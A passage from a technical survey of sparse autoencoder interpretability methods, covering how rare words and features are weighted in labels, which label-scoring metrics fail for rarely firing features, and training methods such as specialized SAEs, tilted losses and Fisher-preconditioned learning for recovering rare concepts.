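PMI ranks the typo higher because it measures only how overrepresented a word is, not how much evidence there is. If the corpus contained five million strings that each occurred once, about five would appear among the feature's 1,000 tokens by chance, and each would score 19.9 bits. Robertson's relevance weight has the same problem. Even with the usual correction of adding 0.5 to each count, it gives "sabotage" 11.0 bits and the typo 21.5.

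Multiplying PMI by the word's share solves this problem, but common words again rank too high. "The" is only six times as common as expected, but its share is 15 times that of "sabotage", so it scores higher despite its lower PMI.

Wu and colleagues' formula is close to this product but omits the division by p(f). Because p(f | w) is at most one, its logarithm is never positive, so the highest possible score is zero. An unrelated word scores almost zero because its p(w | f) is tiny. For these counts, the formula as written would give −5.2 to "the", −0.18 to "sabotage" and 0 to the typo, and it would rank unrelated words above "sabotage". Their published lists often contain related words, so their program may calculate the score differently. Dividing by p(f) would avoid this problem because words associated with the feature would then score above zero.

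TF-IDF works here because "the" appears in nearly every document, but that depends on how the text is divided. In the table, the feature's 1,000 tokens count as one document and are compared with a million documents of 1,000 tokens each, of which 99% contain "the" and 1% contain "sabotage". If the documents were ten tokens long and the words were scattered at random, about 40% of them would contain "the", which would score 395, while "sabotage" would score 266.

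Another option is to adjust the strength of the correction:

weighted PMI = log p(w | f) − λ·log p(w)

With λ at 0, this ranks words by their share, and with λ at 1 it is ordinary PMI. In the example, "the" ranks first if λ is below 0.318, the typo ranks first if λ is above 0.325, and "sabotage" ranks first only between those values. Nobody could expect to find that narrow range without already knowing the answer.

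A minimum count works better. If researchers ignore words that appear fewer than five times among the feature's tokens and rank the rest by PMI, "sabotage" ranks first by a wide margin. But this only works if the feature fires often enough. If it had fired on only 100 tokens, "sabotage" would have appeared about twice and the rule would have removed it. With so few examples, a weighting formula cannot reliably distinguish a rare but meaningful word from one that appeared by chance.

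### Reweighting in practice

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which uses weighted PMI to label neurons in image networks. MILAN describes the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly. One model estimates how likely a person would be to use a description for those images, and another estimates how likely they would be to use it for any neuron. Ordinary PMI tended to produce awkward descriptions because it penalized common words such as "the" that a fluent phrase needs. MILAN therefore reduces the weight on the second estimate, λ, to 0.2 and considers only descriptions that are already likely for the images.

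MILAN's correction raised agreement with human descriptions in all four networks tested, compared with ordinary captioning. The score rose from 0.27 to 0.35 in one network, but only from 0.30 to 0.31 in another. The people writing the descriptions had seen only the images that most strongly activated each neuron, so the comparison shows that reweighting improves descriptions of those images, but not that it reveals what they leave out.

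*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) used CLIP, a model that measures how well words match images, to choose labels for neurons from a fixed list. It tested several scores on the final layer of an image classifier, where the correct label of each neuron is known. A version of weighted PMI that gave more weight to images near the top of the ranking was correct 76.8% of the time, averaged over four sets of images. Ordinary weighted PMI reached 61.2%, while a score that compared rankings reached 68.4% without correcting for common labels. The way a method uses the examples can matter more than whether it corrects for frequency.

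CLIP-Dissect also shows an advantage of choosing from a vocabulary. Oikarinen and Weng ran it on a set of images that contained no dogs, and it still named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons. A method that only summarizes the strongest images would be unlikely to do this. CLIP-Dissect can because CLIP recognizes when an image resembles a concept, even if the image doesn't show it. The method therefore still uses the neuron's activations, whereas Wu and colleagues' word lists don't use them.

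The same weights can also apply to features instead of words. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained an SAE on a search model that represents each passage as a single vector. Features that fired on many passages tended to be abstract and hard to interpret, so Park et al. multiplied each feature's activation by an IDF weight based on how many passages the feature fires on. After weighting, the top feature for a passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s was one for financial and social benchmarks of that period, with an activation of 5.80, compared with 1.62 for the next feature.

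People who saw only the descriptions and weighted activations of a passage's features picked the right passage out of ten 94.3% of the time. That result does not show how much the weighting contributed, but *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tested the weighting's effect on tasks such as matching mathematical statements written in different formal languages. Without inverse document frequency (IDF) weighting, which favors rare features, SAE features did worse than the model's ordinary activations in 15 of 18 comparisons and barely better in the other three. IDF weighting with a random dictionary did worse than the ordinary activations on every task. The benefit therefore came from combining learned features with IDF weighting.

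Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, a data-analysis toolkit first released in December 2025, looked for pairs of features that occur together unexpectedly often. They used normalized PMI, which divides PMI by the largest value it could have for a pair that occurs together that often:

NPMI(i, j) = PMI(i, j) ÷ (−log p(i, j))

A pair that always occurs together scores 1, and an unrelated pair scores 0. Keeping only pairs whose labels had different meanings excluded obvious ones such as "dog" and "pet". In one test, ten generated texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, were hidden among 990 ordinary texts. The method found the combinations, while a language model reading the same texts missed some when the order changed.

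Normalizing does not remove the advantage of very rare items. In the sabotage example, NPMI is 0.12 for "the", 0.43 for "sabotage" and 0.67 for the typo. Two features that each fire on only one text get a perfect score of 1 if it is the same text. Jiang and colleagues therefore had a language model label the texts again to check the pairs their method found in real data. They also labeled each feature using ten random passages on which it fires and ten on which it does not, rather than relying on its strongest examples.

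### What reweighting cannot repair

Reweighting helps when the examples contain evidence for a topic but common words hide it. It works best on many examples from the whole activation range, with a minimum count. It cannot turn a word-level feature into a conceptual one, even when the comparison data is well chosen. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranked features in Gemma 3 4B by how much more often they fired on examples of reasoning than on other text. Of the top 100 features, 96 responded mainly to particular tokens. The other four depended on context, but on inspection none of them represented reasoning. Words typical of reasoning are more frequent there than in other text, so correcting for their general frequency does not remove them.

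That ranking also favored common features. To avoid dividing by zero, it added 0.01 to both frequencies before dividing one by the other. A feature that fired on half the reasoning samples and 5% of the others would score 8.5. One that fired only on reasoning samples, but on just a thousandth of them, would score 1.1.

Reweighting cannot help with features that never fire on the available text. One alternative is to generate examples. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses a model that writes text to activate a chosen direction. The researchers tested it on 512 features from a dictionary of 131,000, generating eight texts for each. For 89% of the features, at least one text activated the feature. For 31%, the best text activated it more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten million tokens. Generated examples can therefore show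 activating text that a corpus lacks, but this text may differ from what usually activates the feature.

Reweighting also cannot recover a concept if the SAE never learned a feature for it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method changes only the explanations and not any frequency bias in the dictionary itself. They suggest addressing that bias with new SAE designs or training objectives.

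## Can tests of a feature be trusted when it rarely fires?

Several common tests of features stop working when a feature rarely fires. A label that covers twice as many inputs as it should can still score nearly perfectly, and an average over a dictionary can hide the results for either its common features or its rare ones. The evidence on whether rare features fire reliably is mixed, and none of it covers concepts that occur as rarely as one token in a million.

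### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Researchers usually test a feature's label by comparing two lists. One records how strongly the feature fires on each input, and the other records whether the label applies to that input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that nearly all published tests fit this pattern and that many differ mainly in how they turn the two lists into a score.

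Their example is a neuron that fires only on pets. The test data contains six images (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo), and the neuron fires on the first three. Here the label corresponds to the alarm. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the label covers, and precision is the share of the inputs the label covers on which the neuron fires. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs where the label applies and the neuron fires, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

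| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a unit fires on all pets and nothing else, recall scores the labels "pet" and "animal" equally, precision scores "pet" and "dog" equally, and only IoU gives its top score to "pet" alone. Perhaps the most common test, showing people a unit's strongest examples and asking whether the label fits, measures only recall, so it can't distinguish "pet" from "animal".

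Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests and applied them to 18 scores. The missing-labels test randomly removes half of the inputs that the correct label covers. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the label covers twice as many. A useful score should fall in both cases. The researchers checked how often each score fell by more than 0.001, using real neurons and probes from image and language models as well as simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall more than 90% of the time in every test.

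Five scores passed: IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the curve of precision against recall). On real units, recall never fell when the label became too broad, while AUC fell in 59% of cases and accuracy in 70%. Accuracy was even less reliable when the label became too narrow, falling in only 24% of cases.

### Why accuracy and AUC fail for rare features

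The reason is the same imbalance that makes a probe's accuracy misleading. Suppose that a feature fires on a fraction p of inputs and that a label covers all of these plus an equal number of others. The label is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, so accuracy is 1 − p. AUC counts ties as half, and the firing inputs tie with the fraction p ÷ (1 − p) of silent inputs that the label also covers, which gives:

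AUC = 1 − p ÷ (2(1 − p))

IoU = p ÷ 2p = 0.5

F1 = 2p ÷ (p + 2p) = 0.67

A correct label would score 1 on all four. The overly broad label scores as follows:

| Feature fires on | Accuracy | AUC | Correlation | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 10 | 0.9 | 0.944 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 0.9999995 | 0.707 | 0.5 |

Inputs where the feature does not fire and the label does not apply raise accuracy and AUC, and for a rare feature these are almost all inputs. IoU and F1 leave them out, and correlation compensates for them by dividing by how much the feature and the label each vary. If a feature fires on one input in a million, and its label covers those inputs plus 99 times as many others, accuracy is still 0.9999, while IoU is 0.01.

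The simulations followed this pattern. For neurons that fired on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall detected the extra labels, and the failures appeared as firing became rarer. Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when, instead of adding random labels, they replaced the correct concept with a real broader category.

Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. The team also measured how well each metric separated correct labels from incorrect ones for units whose function they already knew. Correlation did best, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for AUC and 0.72 for accuracy. However, most of these units were in the final layer of a classifier and may not behave like features inside a language model.

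### Which inputs to score

Even a good metric can fail if the inputs are poorly sampled. IoU and F1 depend on how many inputs the label covers, including those where the feature doesn't fire, and checking the label on every input takes a lot of work. Language model researchers have often reduced this work by scoring a mixture of strongly activating and random inputs. When Oikarinen and colleagues calculated correlation on 25 inputs from the 0.2% that activated the feature most strongly and 25 random ones, it detected the extra labels in only 60% of cases, compared with more than 99% for inputs sampled uniformly.

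Testing a rare feature's label on random inputs will rarely show that the label is too broad. If a feature fires on one input in a thousand and its label also covers another one in a thousand where the feature doesn't fire, a sample of 25 random inputs has about a 2.5% chance of including any of the wrongly covered inputs.

Researchers can get around the shortage of examples by having a model generate inputs that fit the label, then counting how many make the feature fire. This estimates only precision, so it favors labels that are too narrow. The label "dogs" would score perfectly on the pets neuron, for example, because every generated picture of a dog would activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining precision on generated inputs with recall on existing data to get an F1 score. That seems well suited to rare features, because a computer can find the firings in a large corpus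 and someone only has to check the label on those. But a feature that fires on one token in a million will fire only about ten times in ten million tokens, so the estimate of recall will be rough.

### Averaging over a dictionary

Researchers also use label scores to compare whole dictionaries, usually by averaging over randomly chosen features. In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that this average can hide features that fire often but that nobody can interpret. They describe an extreme case in which most of an SAE's features each respond to one specific pair of adjacent tokens, while a much smaller group reconstructs everything else. A random sample would consist almost entirely of the token-pair features, which are easy to label, so the dictionary would score very well even though the features responsible for most of the reconstruction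 were uninterpretable.

They recommend also reporting an average that weights each feature by how often it fires. With sᵢ for the label score of feature i, pᵢ for the share of tokens on which it fires and n for the number of features:

plain average = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …) ÷ n

weighted average = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …) ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)

The choice of average mattered when the team compared several types of SAE, each with 131,000 features, on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The plain averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted averages showed that most types became harder to interpret as more features fired per token. In the two types whose scores the team broke down by frequency, common features were harder to interpret than rare ones. This is encouraging for rare features, but the team scored labels by Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and failed both of Oikarinen and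 colleagues' tests.

The weighted average estimates how well we understand the feature behind a random firing in ordinary text, while the plain average estimates how well we understand a random entry in the dictionary. The weighted average is better for making sense of a typical prompt, but it reintroduces frequency bias for someone looking for a rare concept.

For example, suppose a dictionary has 100 features that each fire on 10% of tokens and a million that each fire on one token in a million. On average, a token then activates ten common features and one rare one.

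| Label scores | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Common features 0.2, rare features 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Common features 0.9, rare features 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.84 |

The first row shows the problem that Smith and colleagues wanted to expose. In the second row, the weighted average is high even though a million features have poor labels. Raising one rare feature's score from 0 to 1 would change that average by less than one ten-millionth.

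Reporting scores separately for each frequency band avoids both problems, as long as the bands include the rare features. Smith and colleagues note that their earlier work excluded features that fired too rarely to supply enough data.

### Does the feature fire on similar text?

A label can correctly describe every observed firing of a feature, yet the feature may not fire on other texts that fit the label equally well. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a feature's sensitivity in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* as the probability that it fires on texts similar to the ones that activate it. If a feature for harmful requests has low sensitivity, the examples collected for it may all be harmful requests, but it will fail to fire on many similar requests.

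To measure sensitivity, Tian and colleagues collected 15 passages that activate each feature, including the ten that activate it most strongly. They gave these to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and asked it for ten new texts with the same properties. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which the feature fires. The method does not use a label for the feature, so a bad label cannot cause a low score.

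In a test on a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features, 1,347 features had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts written to imitate their real examples, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. Poor imitations are unlikely to explain these failures. In a blind check of features with high label scores, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

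The correlation between frequency and sensitivity was only −0.06, so rarer features were not noticeably less sensitive. But the study required at least 15 examples in a sample of two million tokens, which excludes features that fire less than about once per 133,000 tokens. It also excluded features that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Finding 15 examples of a feature that fires on one token in a million would take about 15 million tokens, which is easy to process. For a feature that fires on one in a billion, it would take 15 billion, roughly as much text as Google DeepMind used to train its largest public SAEs.

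### The cutoff in TopK SAEs

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (September 2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues reported a problem that they consider specific to rare features. They measured sensitivity with paraphrases instead of new texts, checking how often a feature that fires on a passage still fires when the passage is reworded. They studied TopK SAEs, in which at most k features can fire. The SAE scores every feature, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative scores among the k.

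The team trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with three dictionary sizes and three values of k. Averaged over dictionary sizes, the results were:

| k | Sensitivity of rare features | Texts with a crowded cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Dictionary size made little difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. Reconstruction improved as k rose. In the largest dictionary, the mean squared error fell from 1.35 to 0.89. Someone who chose k by reconstruction alone would therefore have picked the SAEs whose rare features were least reliable.

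Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to small changes in ranking near the cutoff. If k is 128 and a feature has the 128th highest score, a small change in wording may let another feature overtake it, so that it stops firing even if its own score has barely changed. In one example, rewording a sentence about the appeal of the band BIGBANG across languages moved a feature from 128th place to 155th. A larger k puts the cutoff among lower scores, which are closer together. In the table, a cutoff is crowded if the last score kept and the first one rejected differ by less than 0.01.

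A feature was more likely to keep firing in the paraphrase if its score was further above the cutoff. Of the firings closest to the cutoff, 94% disappeared, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Features can drop out because others overtake them, but at high k the lowest scores kept are often negative. Zero is then the effective cutoff, and a feature can drop out without being overtaken. The same pattern appeared in a Gemma Scope SAE that gives each feature its own threshold, where 62% of firings near the threshold disappeared, compared with 1.5% of those far above it.

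### How rare were the rare features?

Huang and colleagues call a feature rare if it fires on 0.5% to 5% of activations. In their largest dictionary at k = 128, about 8,760 of the roughly 11,900 live features fired too rarely to be included in the comparison. The "rare" features were therefore among the quarter of live features that fired most often, and even the rarest of them fired 5,000 times as often as a feature for a one-in-a-million concept.

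The loss was also less specific to rare features than the paper suggests. When dictionary size and k increased together, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare features and by about as much, from 0.683 to 0.617, for features that fired on 5% to 50% of activations. Only the most common features stayed above 0.95, and the largest dictionary had just 24 of them. Each fired on at least half of all activations, so it would often have stayed active even if the paraphrase had been unrelated text.

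Another difficulty is that the SAEs learned from activations at single tokens, but the team ran the paraphrase test on activations averaged over each text. In one check, rare features that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase of an *unrelated* text 45% of the time. That is far above the 5% limit for a rare feature, so features that are rare among single tokens seem to be common in these averages.

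Tian and colleagues found the opposite pattern for all the features they tested. Sensitivity rose slightly when more features could fire (a higher k), and it fell as dictionaries grew, from at least 0.92 with 65,000 features to at most 0.87 with a million. These trends held after they adjusted for feature frequency. The results probably differ because Tian and colleagues started mainly from a feature's strongest examples, while Huang and colleagues counted every firing. A higher k adds many weak firings to Huang and colleagues' count, and these are the easiest to lose. It also gives a feature more chances to fire on a new text, which would raise sensitivity in Tian and colleagues' test.

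### Keeping features above the cutoff

Huang and colleagues tried to repair the problem by adding a term to the training loss. For each feature that fires on a text, the term looks at the paraphrase and compares the feature's score there, a, with a smoothed average, B, of the eight scores just below the cutoff:

penalty = max(0, 0.01 − (a − B))

The penalty is zero when the feature stays clearly ahead of its nearest competitors and grows as the feature falls behind them. On 1,712 pairs of texts and paraphrases not used to choose the method, the penalty raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555. Reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888, and the share of features that were alive barely changed. A cruder approach that widened the gap at every cutoff quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare features less sensitive.

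The repair helped less in other models. Rare-feature sensitivity rose by 1.7 points in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where it was already 0.929, and fell by 0.8 points in Gemma 2 9B.

Much of the gain in GPT-2 also seems to come from features firing more often in general. In the check with unrelated texts, the repair raised the share of firings that recurred on a true paraphrase from 69.0% to 75.5%, and the share that recurred on an unrelated text from 45.2% to 50.7%. The gap between the two shares therefore grew by only about one point. A feature that fired on everything would have perfect sensitivity, so the measure needs this control.

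### Absorption

A feature can also miss cases because a more specific feature fires on them instead, which researchers call absorption. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not fire on "short" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. The examples where the general feature fires would all look right, so they wouldn't reveal the exception.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *C2R* why ordinary training encourages absorption. Suppose a batch contains 100 words starting with S, ten of which are "short". Starting with S adds a vector of length 1 to the activations, and the meaning of "short" adds another of length 1 at right angles. If a general feature represents the first vector and a specific feature represents the second, the general one fires on all 100 words and the specific one on ten, for a total firing strength of 110. Alternatively, the specific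 feature can point along the sum of the two vectors and fire at strength 1.41, while the general one does not fire on "short". The total is then 90 + 14.1 = 104.1, and the reconstruction is just as good. A sparsity penalty therefore favors absorption. So does a TopK limit, because "short" now uses one of the k places instead of two.

Their remedy adds a penalty for pairs of features that point in similar directions. The penalty squares each feature's firing strengths, sums them over the whole batch and takes the square root. In the example, keeping the features separate gives √100 + √10 = 13.2, and absorption gives √90 + √20 = 14.0, so absorption now has the higher penalty. Jin and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 65,536 features. Over five training runs, it reduced the average absorption rate from 19% to 7%.

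The automated label scores did not reflect this improvement, averaging 0.931 with or without the new penalty. These tests measure whether a label predicts when a feature fires on a few sampled texts, so they can easily miss a few particular words on which a general feature does not fire.

Jin and colleagues found that absorption rates were no higher for rare initial letters than for common ones. One might expect higher rates if rare features were generally less reliable. They tested the features for all 26 letters in a Batch TopK SAE, which applies the limit on firing features to a batch as a whole. The rates for Q, J and X were below 10%, similar to or lower than those for common letters such as C and S. Across the alphabet, absorption rose slightly with frequency. The ordinary correlation was 0.30, which could easily be chance with 26 letters (p = 0.14), and the rank correlation was 0.40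 (p = 0.04).

This makes sense if absorption requires a word to have its own feature, since dictionaries tend to learn features for common words first. A general feature would then be most likely to miss common words, such as "short", and would still fire on rare words that lack their own feature. But 26 letters are a small sample, and even words starting with Q or X are far more common than one token in a million.

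## Can a dictionary be trained to find rare concepts?

Researchers can push a dictionary toward rarer concepts by changing its training data, its loss, its optimizer, or how much of the activations its features have to explain. Changing the data is the most direct method, but it works only for subjects that someone has thought to collect examples of, while the other three methods don't need such examples. All four have produced better dictionaries by some measure, but nobody appears to have used any of them to recover a concept that occurs as rarely as once in a million tokens.

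### Training on retrieved text

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) finetune an existing general-purpose SAE (train it further) on a narrower body of text and call the result a specialized SAE. A concept is more likely to get a feature in text where its base rate is higher. If a search keeps 1% of a corpus and that 1% contains every mention of a concept, the concept's base rate rises a hundredfold. By the threshold that Templeton and colleagues observed, a one-in-a-billion concept would then need a dictionary of about ten million alive features instead of a billion.

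The search starts from a small set of examples, called the seed. In an experiment on physics, the seed was 9,200 tokens of physics papers, and the team used it to select 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText. They compared three ways of searching. BM25 looks for documents that share distinctive words with the seed. Dense retrieval turns each text into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning and picks the texts closest to the seed. Gradient reranking takes a shortlist from either method and scores each text z by how its effect on the SAE's weights compares with that of the seed:

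score(z) = ∇L(z) · ∇L(seed)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the SAE's loss, and a small training step against it lowers the loss. When two texts have gradients that point in similar directions, a step that improves the SAE on one also improves it on the other, so training on a high-scoring text should improve the SAE on the seed's subject.

The team judged each SAE by replacing the activations of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how well the model still predicted physics text. For a given number of active features, finetuning on all of OpenWebText did worst. BM25 did better, dense retrieval did better still, and gradient reranking did slightly better than dense retrieval, whichever search had supplied its shortlist. BM25's results were worse on physics instructions than on papers. Training repeatedly on the seed itself helped on papers but hurt on instructions,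 apparently because the SAE had fitted the seed's format. A second experiment, on toxic text, gave a similar ranking.

Prediction error on physics text is an average, so it mostly reflects words that are common in physics. To get evidence about rare words, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each feature promotes most strongly and counted how many tokens appeared on at least one list. The SAE finetuned on densely retrieved text covered many more rare tokens, often physics terms, than the one finetuned on OpenWebText. But the explanations of its features were no better than the other SAE's at predicting when the features fire.

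### Removing gender from a classifier

The best-known result for specialized SAEs comes from a dataset of professional biographies. Researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. They looked for the SAE features that made the classifier depend on gender, switched them off, and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. The specialized SAEs had received extra training on eight million tokens, retrieved using just five seed biographies.

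The table gives the classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four groups it handled worst. This was 24.4% before any features were switched off, compared with 91.9% for a classifier trained on all four groups.

| SAEs used | After switching off features | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its features | 48.6% | 57.1% |
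| Specialized, starting from the cut version | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Specialization added 12.5 percentage points, but only half a point once the team retrained the classifier. Specialization mattered much more when the dictionary was too small, as it usually is for people looking for rare concepts.

Gender is not a rare concept. The experiment shows that finetuning can adapt a dictionary to a kind of text, and the cut version shows that it can replace missing features, but neither tests whether it finds concepts that are rare in ordinary text. The experiment also compared the finetuned SAEs with the original ones, not with SAEs given the same amount of extra training on random text. The team chose which features to switch off using labels for all four groups, so the figures are a best case.

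A researcher can also change the data without a seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared random samples of activations with samples chosen for diversity, where each new activation had to be far from those already selected. In 79% of comparisons, the diverse samples gave features that were easier to explain. But random samples gave better reconstruction and did better on several tests of controlling the model. Selecting for distance also favors unusually large activations, which don't necessarily contain rare concepts.

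### Giving more weight to the worst errors

A specialized SAE still learns the common concepts of its subject first. Muhamed and colleagues tried to correct this with a tilted loss. If L₁ to Lₙ are the SAE's losses on the n examples in a batch, the tilted loss is:

tilted loss = (1/t) · log[(e^(t·L₁) + e^(t·L₂) + … + e^(t·Lₙ)) ÷ n]

When the tilt t is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. When t is very large, it is close to the largest single loss. Differentiating it shows how much each example counts toward the update:

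weight of example i = e^(t·Lᵢ) ÷ (e^(t·L₁) + e^(t·L₂) + … + e^(t·Lₙ))

Suppose a batch contains 999 examples with a loss of 1 and one example with a loss of 3:

| Tilt t | Weight of the badly reconstructed example |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 96% |

The weight depends on the size of the error, not its cause. A token may have a high loss because it involves a rare concept that the dictionary lacks, because the text is garbled, or because the activation is unusually large. The SAE can never learn to reconstruct noise, so noisy examples keep their high weight throughout training. A rare concept that contributes little to the activations causes only a small error when the SAE leaves it out, so tilting can reduce the concept's influence.

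Tilting is also limited because it compares examples only within a batch. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, an ordinary loss gives each token 1/4,096 of the weight, and the most extreme tilt gives one token all of it. Over all of training, a concept found on one token in a million would receive one millionth of the weight under an ordinary loss. The most extreme tilt could raise that to at most about 0.4%, and only if the concept's token were the worst-reconstructed in its batch every time it appeared.

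Muhamed and colleagues first tested the idea on a tiny model trained on simple stories, using SAEs with 64 features and a tilt of a billion. At that setting, the single worst example in the batch determines almost every update. The tilted SAE reconstructed rare tokens better than an ordinary one but had a slightly higher average error. Its features pointed in more varied directions, and some were more specific than the ordinary SAE's while others were more general.

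With physics text, the team combined tilting with dense retrieval. As they increased the tilt, rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens each SAE covered. But they scaled each SAE's total coverage to 100%, so the number of rare tokens covered may not have increased. Tilting also made features easier to explain, which the team attributes to the features being broader. Broad features help detect that something in a general category is present, but they are less useful for changing one specific behavior. High tilts can also make training slower and numerically unstable.

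### Learning rare features at the same speed

The dictionary with the lowest loss may include a rare concept that the dictionary being trained has not yet learned. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with BeFOND, a method that changes how the dictionary learns.

The reason for slow learning is easiest to see with a single feature. Suppose it is active on a fraction ρ of inputs, always at strength 1, and that we know which inputs those are. Let d be the feature's current direction and d* the best one. On inputs where the feature is active, the gradient of half the squared error is d − d* on average. On all other inputs it is zero, because the feature plays no part in the reconstruction. The average gradient is therefore:

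gradient = ρ(d − d*)

If each training step moves the direction by η times this gradient, the error after s steps is roughly proportional to e^(−ηρs). A feature active on one input in a million then needs 10,000 times as many steps as a feature active on one in a hundred to reduce its error by the same proportion.

BeFOND corrects for this using the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in a parameter alters what the model predicts about the data. Changing a feature's direction alters predictions only on inputs where the feature is active, so its Fisher information is proportional to ρ. In this simple case it equals ρ, and dividing the gradient by it gives:

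ρ(d − d*) ÷ ρ = d − d*

The frequency cancels, and every feature's error shrinks as e^(−ηs). This kind of adjustment is called Fisher preconditioning. For a whole dictionary, a matrix of how often each pair of features is active together replaces ρ. Vafaii and colleagues prove that the cancellation is then exact if the features' inferred activity stays fixed during the update and the model's prior over which features occur together matches what is inferred from the batch. BeFOND meets the first condition by design, but the second holds only approximately in real training.

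The gain over current practice is smaller than the formula suggests because most SAEs are trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by an estimate of its typical size. For a rare feature, this size is proportional to √ρ, so Adam already removes part of the disadvantage but leaves a factor of √ρ. In an idealized version of the example, the one-in-a-million feature would be learned about 100 times more slowly than the one-in-a-hundred feature, rather than 10,000 times.

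BeFOND also replaces the one-step calculation that an ordinary SAE uses to determine which features are present. It starts from an estimate of how common each feature is and revises it repeatedly, lowering a feature's probability when another feature already explains the same part of the activations. The paper compares this to finding wet grass, which could mean rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less so. Starting from the base rate provides the correction that a probe trained on balanced data lacks.

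### How well BeFOND finds rare features

Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, using dictionaries of the same size. They used F1 to score how well each method detected the rarest quarter of the features. They also retuned three common SAE designs, mainly by reviving features that had stopped firing or by ensuring that each feature fired at least sometimes during training:

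| Method | Rare-feature F1 | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.187 | 0.729 |
| BatchTopK | 0.298 | 0.585 |
| Matryoshka | 0.405 | 0.846 |
| BeFOND | 0.952 | not applicable |

BeFOND did best by a wide margin, but retuning the JumpReLU dictionary closed much of the gap. The share of its features that were dead, meaning they had stopped learning, fell from about half to about 2%. Dead features therefore caused much of the trouble with rare features. Huang and colleagues tried to fix a different problem by keeping live features above the cutoff.

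Another comparison suggests that the learning rule itself matters. BeFOND reached an F1 of 0.280 on rare features after 1,000 updates, while two versions with an ordinary gradient still scored lower after 100,000. One of those versions used the same kind of repeated inference as BeFOND. However, the researchers tuned each version separately, so the learning rule was not the only difference.

None of these features was very rare. The researchers set their frequencies between 0.05% and 40% of inputs, so even the rarest would have appeared about 100,000 times in the 200 million training examples. The dictionary also had room for every feature. Fisher preconditioning should help most under these conditions, because it changes how quickly training approaches the best dictionary, not which dictionary is best. When a dictionary is too small to represent every concept, the lowest loss still comes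 from representing the concepts that reduce it most.

### Six million tokens against eight billion

On a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND needed surprisingly little data. Vafaii and colleagues used the 113 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, but allowed each classifier only one feature. With about 524,000 features, BeFOND matched a Gemma Scope SAE trained on eight billion tokens after seeing about six million:

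| Method | Training tokens | Accuracy with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 8 billion | 77.4% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 77.3% |
| Matryoshka | 50 million | 77.4% |
| BeFOND | about 6 million | about 77.4% |
| BeFOND | 50 million | 78.9% |

The ratio of more than a thousand overstates the benefit of the new method. Two ordinary SAEs trained on 50 million tokens did about as well as Gemma Scope, so most of its eight billion tokens made little difference to this test. Using smaller dictionaries for the same model, Ghosh and colleagues also found that ordinary SAEs trained on five million tokens did about as well on one-feature classification as those trained on 500 million. The six million figure also excludes the 500 million tokens that the BeFOND team used to rescale the activations before training. The team gave the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs rescaled activations too, so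 comparing BeFOND with them is fairer, and its advantage over them was about 1.5 percentage points.

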